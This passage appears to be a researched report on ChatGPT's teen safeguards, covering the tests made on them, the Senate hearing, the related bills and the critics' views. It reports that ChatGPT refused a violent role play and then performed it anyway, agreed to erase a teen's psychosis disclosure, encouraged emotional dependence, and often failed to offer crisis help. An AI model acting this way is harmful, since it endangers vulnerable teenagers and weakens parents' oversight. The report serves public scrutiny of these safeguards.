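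OpenAI disputes the trend, telling Axios that its larger-scale data showed an increase in the hotline resources displayed to under-18s over the period, according to Fried (2026), in *Not safe for kids*. Both findings could be true if OpenAI showed more hotlines overall, for instance in conversations about drugs, but fewer in response to the institute's prompts about depression. Fried's article gives no figures from OpenAI, and a rise in the number displayed would not show whether the right teenagers saw them.

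The replies had also become about half as long, which should help someone in distress, but on matched prompts their reading level had risen from roughly eighth grade to tenth. Before the launch, nearly every reply to a prompt that needed a referral contained at least one question, often to check whether the teenager was safe at that moment, but afterwards only 13% did. The loss of these questions may be more serious than the harder reading level, because a clinician uses the answers to judge how urgent the danger is.

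### What held and what did not

*ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards*, an NPR report (Chatterjee, 2026), said the assessment found that most of the safeguards failed. The institute itself put it less strongly, and some important protections held. ChatGPT generally did not help with suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, and in the tests it refused every request for explicit romantic or sexual role play. The clinicians judged much of its advice sound, and in some areas better than before the launch. On eating disorders, for example, it recognised physical danger signs and repeatedly urged the teenager to tell her mother and see a doctor.

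The institute believed ChatGPT's main failure was that it did not connect teenagers with help often enough. It required ChatGPT to offer a crisis resource in at least 95% of the cases that needed one, and ChatGPT fell short in three categories: suicide and self-harm, psychosis and mania, and disordered eating. In the suicide and self-harm cases, ChatGPT offered a resource 88% of the time, both before and after the launch.

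ChatGPT followed some of its other rules inconsistently. It said it would not act out a violent scene, then acted it out in the next sentence. When a tester described symptoms of psychosis and then claimed to have been joking, ChatGPT agreed to delete the disclosure from its memory, though it also recommended talking to an adult. It also still talked like a friend when a tester wrote that her friends thought she talked to it too much, replying, "You don't have to stop talking to me", the same words it had used before the launch.

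The settings that parents can schedule were weaker than their names suggest. Quiet hours shut the app, but testers found a way around them. Study Hours were easier to leave, and ChatGPT then completed every assignment testers gave it. OpenAI told Axios that it included the exit deliberately because, after consulting teenagers and education experts, it wanted a flexible tool rather than a lock. Its help page correctly states that Study Hours do not block access to ChatGPT. Testers saw only two break reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts.

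The institute also tested age prediction. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to 19-year-olds, talking about middle school and puberty and eventually saying they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies, but the accounts stayed in the adult version. OpenAI responded that a prediction can take up to two weeks, with some extra protection in the meantime. The test was too short to show that the system would never have moved the accounts, but it does show that a 13-year-old can spend at least a week, and by OpenAI's timetable up to two, in the adult version after telling ChatGPT their age.

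## How senators, witnesses and critics judged the measures

Hawley gave his verdict on OpenAI's plans within hours of their publication, before there was anything to test.

### The timing of the posts

Hawley said Altman's post "just coincidentally came out this morning" and added, with some sarcasm, that ChatGPT would now "amend its ways". Josh Golin, who runs the children's online safety group Fairplay, also objected to the timing. According to O'Brien (2025), in *ChatGPT went from homework helper to confidant to ‘suicide coach’*, he called a splashy announcement on the eve of a damaging hearing "a fairly common tactic" and said Meta uses it all the time. Semafor's *Uncommon bonds* described such steps as a possible attempt to ward off federal regulation.

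OpenAI does not appear to have answered the charge. Its best defence is that on 2 September it had already promised parental controls within a month, and it would have had to explain them before launching them. It was also under pressure from the lawsuit and the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry, so it had reasons to publish in mid-September even without a hearing.

OpenAI probably timed the posts for the morning of the hearing, though nobody at the company seems to have confirmed it. Age prediction, the largest new promise, had no launch date, so OpenAI could have announced it a week earlier or later without affecting the project. The company later released both age prediction and the parental controls, so the promises were not empty.

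### Promises or lawsuits

More fundamentally, Hawley objected to relying on companies' promises. He said AI companies "cannot be trusted with this power" and would not change until they had to face a jury. In his experience, companies answer every proposal from Congress by saying that algorithms are hard to rewrite, but he said that letting victims sue would not be hard.

Durbin, a former trial lawyer, agreed. He announced the AI LEAD Act, which would create a federal right to sue AI companies for harm their systems cause, and compared the task with his campaign against tobacco. He said 25% of schoolchildren used tobacco when he began and fewer than 5% do now. But he credited that fall to many battles, including the ban on smoking on planes, so his example supports direct regulation as much as lawsuits.

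OpenAI's conduct gives the two senators some support, since it outlined new safeguards on the day the Raines sued. But the Raines sued under existing state law, so companies already faced some of the pressure Hawley wanted. A federal law could add certainty, because the families' strict liability claims may fail if a court accepts the defence that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product, and Congress could write a law that applies either way. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, rejected that defence, telling the hearing that AI is a product "like a toaster or an automobile except it's intangible".

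Lawsuits usually begin after someone has been hurt, and several witnesses wanted Congress to act earlier. Doe asked for safety testing and outside certification before AI products reach the public, and Torney wanted mandatory testing as well as liability. When Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, asked whether anyone favoured stopping states from regulating AI, no witness did.

The case against heavy regulation came from outside the hearing. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, Ambrose (2026) warns that nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety could leave companies with inconsistent rules that still fail to protect children. Ambrose prefers transparency, industry standards, good parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. OpenAI's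 measures are close to this, except on transparency. The company has published no error rates for age prediction and no count of linked families, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether the voluntary approach is working.

Golin raised that problem again when ChatGPT for Teens came out in August 2026. In Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*, he said some of the product looked like a step in the right direction, but there was "no accountability mechanism" if the safeguards failed. He wanted to know how many chats OpenAI flags each day, how many people review them and how long they spend on each.

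### What became of the letter and the bills

Two days after the hearing, Senator Hawley demanded that OpenAI, Character.AI, Google, Meta and Snap hand over documents on their chatbot policies by 17 October 2025. *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025), published by his office, reproduces the letter, in which he wrote that safeguards and parental controls often appeared to be "either nonexistent or unworkable". He did not mention what OpenAI had just promised. OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Probed Over Risks to Teen Safety After Senate Testimony* (2025). Neither Hawley nor OpenAI appears to have said publicly whether the company handed anything over.

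Hawley's GUARD Act got further, winning unanimous approval from the Judiciary Committee on 30 April 2026. It would ban companies from offering minors AI companions that simulate relationships or emotional interaction, and require chatbots to tell all users that they are not human and have no professional credentials. It would also create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicit them to commit self-harm or violence, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), published by his office. Blumenthal, who backed the bill, told the committee "I'm done with 'trust us'", in remarks his office published. Civil liberties and privacy groups objected that the language was too broad, The Record reported in *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*.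 Neither the GUARD Act nor the AI LEAD Act appears to have reached a vote in the full Senate.

The House and Senate also disagree about wider legislation on children's online safety. The House overwhelmingly passed a package in late June 2026, but differences with the Senate's versions left its future unclear, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). A Senate committee then advanced four proposals of its own, covering addictive design and chatbots. Several senators have called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

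In November 2026 Hawley and Durbin were still trying to expand the right to sue. One of their bills would help victims of child sexual exploitation sue platforms that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly promoted or facilitated the abuse. It is part of an amendment to the Senate's annual defence bill, and Durbin wants Congress to pass it before he retires in January, according to Mollenkamp (2026), in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*. As described, it would not cover a claim like the Raines', which concerns suicide rather than sexual abuse.

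On 16 November the two senators introduced another bill, which addresses a problem Doe had described in her testimony. It would stop companies from using agreements made before a dispute to keep cases about minors harmed online out of court. Doe testified that Character.AI had forced her case into private arbitration by relying on a contract her son supposedly signed at 15, which capped the company's liability at $100, and had then refused to take part. Myriam Gilles, a law professor at Northwestern University, told the subcommittee that victims have a right to sue "in name only" if companies can push their cases into secret arbitration.

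### How much to ask of parents

At the September hearing, Senator Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, asked each witness what one change would help most. Raine replied that parental controls were "the very, very minimum". He said he wouldn't want even a 20-year-old to hear what ChatGPT had told his son, and he wanted "some sense of morality" built into the model for users of every age. He thought OpenAI could do this because ChatGPT already shut down conversations on some politically sensitive topics. Refusing a topic is easier than recognising danger that builds over months, but the comparison supports his narrower point that OpenAI chose which conversations to stop.

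In his opening statement Raine had also criticised OpenAI's "thin promises", referring to the pledges the company made on the day he sued, not the posts published on the morning of the hearing. He went on to complain about the company's 120-day plan.

All five witnesses answered written questions after the hearing. Raine assessed the finished parental controls a month later in *Questions for the Record*, his replies to Senators Cory Booker and Adam Schiff. He called the controls "limited new safeguards" and wrote that his family remained concerned. He cited Fowler's early test in the Washington Post, in which the columnist got around them within minutes. Raine wrote that shifting responsibility for a dangerous product to parents was "offensive" and "ineffective".

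Raine's own case shows why parental controls might be ineffective. His family thought ChatGPT was a homework helper, so they would have had little reason to look for safety settings. Raine also believes that OpenAI's systems flagged Adam's conversations but nobody contacted the family. The alerts address that complaint, but OpenAI sends them only to parents who have linked accounts, and a parent who sees no danger may never do so.

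Doe had set screen-time limits and parental controls, and her son had no social media accounts, yet he came to serious harm while using Character.AI. Her experience doesn't establish whether OpenAI's controls would have worked, because she was using different ones. But it shows that a careful parent can limit a child's phone use without knowing what a chatbot is telling the child. Parents using OpenAI's controls are in a similar position, because they cannot read the conversations and depend on the alerts.

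Blumenthal compared this with blaming a driver for a crash when the car's brakes were defective. Golin would prefer to start every teenager on the most protective settings and let parents loosen them. He told Engadget that most parents never use oversight tools, partly because companies make them hard to find. Engadget also reported that the Cybersafety Research Center had tested 86 safety features on Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube and found that 51 did not work as described or were difficult to use.

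OpenAI has addressed part of this criticism. Its content limits no longer depend on a linked parent account, but families still have to turn on quiet hours.

Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who studies eating disorders at Washington University in St. Louis, supported the new alerts to parents because one of the most effective treatments for teenagers relies on their families. She acknowledged that some parents are unhelpful or part of the problem. Golin agreed that parents should know when a child is struggling, but he wanted OpenAI to try the alerts on a smaller group first to see whether they led to better outcomes.

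### Whether minors should use chatbots at all

The witnesses disagreed on how far to keep teenagers away from chatbots. Garcia said the technology in its current form was not safe for children and called for proper age verification to keep everyone under 18 off chatbots. Torney's answer to Britt was "Robust age assurance and no AI companions for minors", which would still let teenagers use chatbots for other things. Prinstein, who did not call for a ban, wanted products to have safe defaults for young people, remind them often that they are not talking to a human, and never pose as therapists. He also wanted companies to stop selling children's data.

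Torney's position depends on distinguishing companions from assistants. That is fairly easy with Character.AI, where users choose a character to talk to, but Adam Raine began using ChatGPT for homework, and his father said it gradually became a confidant. A ban on companions could therefore miss ChatGPT unless the law defined companions by how they behave rather than how companies market them. The GUARD Act's wording seems intended to do this by covering simulated relationships and emotional interaction. That wording also helps explain the complaint that the bill is too broad, since almost any friendly chatbot might qualify.

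OpenAI's August 2026 rules against romantic language and emotional dependence address the same worry without excluding teenagers. Canadian Lawyer's *Tech Justice Law demands transparency as OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT for Teens* quotes Ann O'Leary, the company's head of global policy, as saying "We want to treat teens like teens". OpenAI argues for giving teenagers access to AI, citing its guidance for families and its work with outside experts and regulators.

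A 2026 survey by the Youth AI Safety Institute found that 67% of children aged 9 to 17 had used a chatbot. Golin argued in 2025 that, despite teenagers' widespread use of chatbots, OpenAI should not target ChatGPT at minors until it could prove the product safe for them. He called the alternative "uncontrolled experiments on kids". Prinstein told the senators that researchers knew little about long-term effects because the technology was so new. He was concerned that time spent with a chatbot replaces the friendships through which adolescents learn to handle conflict, which would harm them even if every reply were safe.

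A ban would face the same difficulty as the teenage version of ChatGPT, because OpenAI would still have to identify minors. Those who passed as adults would get ChatGPT without the teenage safeguards, and a ban would give more of them a reason to lie about their age. Garcia wants ages verified rather than predicted to prevent this, but every adult would then have to prove their age too.

The critics also disagree about what ChatGPT should do when a teenager mentions self-harm. Raine wrote that minors should not have such conversations with ChatGPT, "period", and that these conversations take the place of talking to people who could step in. Vaishnavi J, a youth safety consultant and former head of youth policy at Meta, worries about how a refusal would feel. *Teen Safety is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers* (J, 2025) describes a teenager who confides that they are lonely, gets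 a flat refusal and looks for comfort somewhere riskier. J would have the chatbot respond kindly and steer the teenager towards people offline. The two positions overlap if ChatGPT declines to continue the discussion but still helps the teenager reach someone who can help, which the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests found it did not do reliably.

### Torney's changing assessment

At the hearing, Torney spoke mostly about Meta and did not comment on OpenAI's new posts. Thirteen days later, in its launch announcement for parental controls, OpenAI quoted him as calling them "a good starting point" for parents and named Common Sense Media among the groups that had helped inform its approach. But he also called the controls "just one piece of the puzzle" and said they worked best alongside family rules and regular conversations.

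Common Sense Media's tests that autumn gave him reasons for doubt. He later told Engadget that some alerts had taken more than 48 hours to arrive and others had never come. The organisation nevertheless kept working with OpenAI, and on 9 January 2026 it announced that the two had joined forces on youth AI safety.

By August 2026 Torney was more sceptical of parental controls in general. He and Radesky welcomed a separate experience for minors, but they pointed to the record of social media, where such controls do little for the majority of families, who find them confusing or never start using them. They also asked OpenAI to disclose how often it fails to send an alert when it should.

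Torney also had practical doubts about the alerts to parents. Lauren Jonas of OpenAI told Engadget that full-time employees review all flagged content before the company notifies a parent, which it aims to do within an hour. Torney pointed out that the reviewers see only what an automated system flags. He also thought OpenAI would need a global workforce to meet the one-hour target, because reviewers need to understand how teenagers talk about distress, which differs between the United States, the Netherlands and Singapore.

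In October the institute called for keeping teenagers off ChatGPT for now, which brought Torney's organisation close to Garcia's position. At the hearing Torney had asked only for a ban on companions, though he had never called the controls sufficient. His organisation hardened its view after testing the product.

### Approval, and objections on behalf of adults

Some commentators approved of OpenAI's direction from the start. Olson (2025), in *ChatGPT’s youth safeguards must be robust, easy to set up*, called the plans a step forward, provided the safeguards were hard for children to get around and easy for parents to find. She had seen parents give up on Apple's and Google's controls. J praised OpenAI for being unusually candid about the conflict between safety, freedom and privacy, but asked how accurate age prediction would have to be.

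Many adult users were less pleased. *Critics slam OpenAI’s parental controls while users rage, “Treat us like adults”* reports that some responded to the parental controls by demanding "Treat us like adults". The controls apply only to teenagers with linked accounts, but age prediction later gave adults a more concrete complaint by mistakenly putting some of them in the teenage version.

The Raines' side wanted to restrict adults further. Meetali Jain, one of the family's lawyers, told Olson that ChatGPT should never give anyone instructions for suicide, and asked why there could not be "bright lines" around such replies. This conflicts, though perhaps only slightly, with the freedom Altman wants adults to have in fiction. A novelist can write about a suicide without working instructions, so a rule against instructions alone would restrict adults far less than a ban on the whole subject.

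Privacy advocates objected to asking adults for identification. Olson compared it to a liquor store asking for ID and thought it worthwhile if it kept a vulnerable child from harm. But OpenAI's contractor can keep images for up to seven days, while a store clerk normally looks at the card and hands it back.

Critics have raised similar objections to the bills in Congress. Ambrose argues that lawmakers have copied ineffective measures, including age verification, from social media bills. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Mullin (2026) opposes a separate bill in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* because he thinks it would restrict families' freedom to make different choices. Parents who want stricter limits and parents who want looser ones could both share that concern.

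J disputes Altman's premise that adults must give up their privacy to protect teenagers. She points to methods such as estimating age on the user's own device and cryptographic proofs, which can confirm that someone is over 18 without revealing who they are. These could reduce what OpenAI learns about its users, though a trusted body would still need to check an adult's age before issuing the proof. J also accepts that collecting less data can make age estimates less accurate, which would put more teenagers in the adult version.
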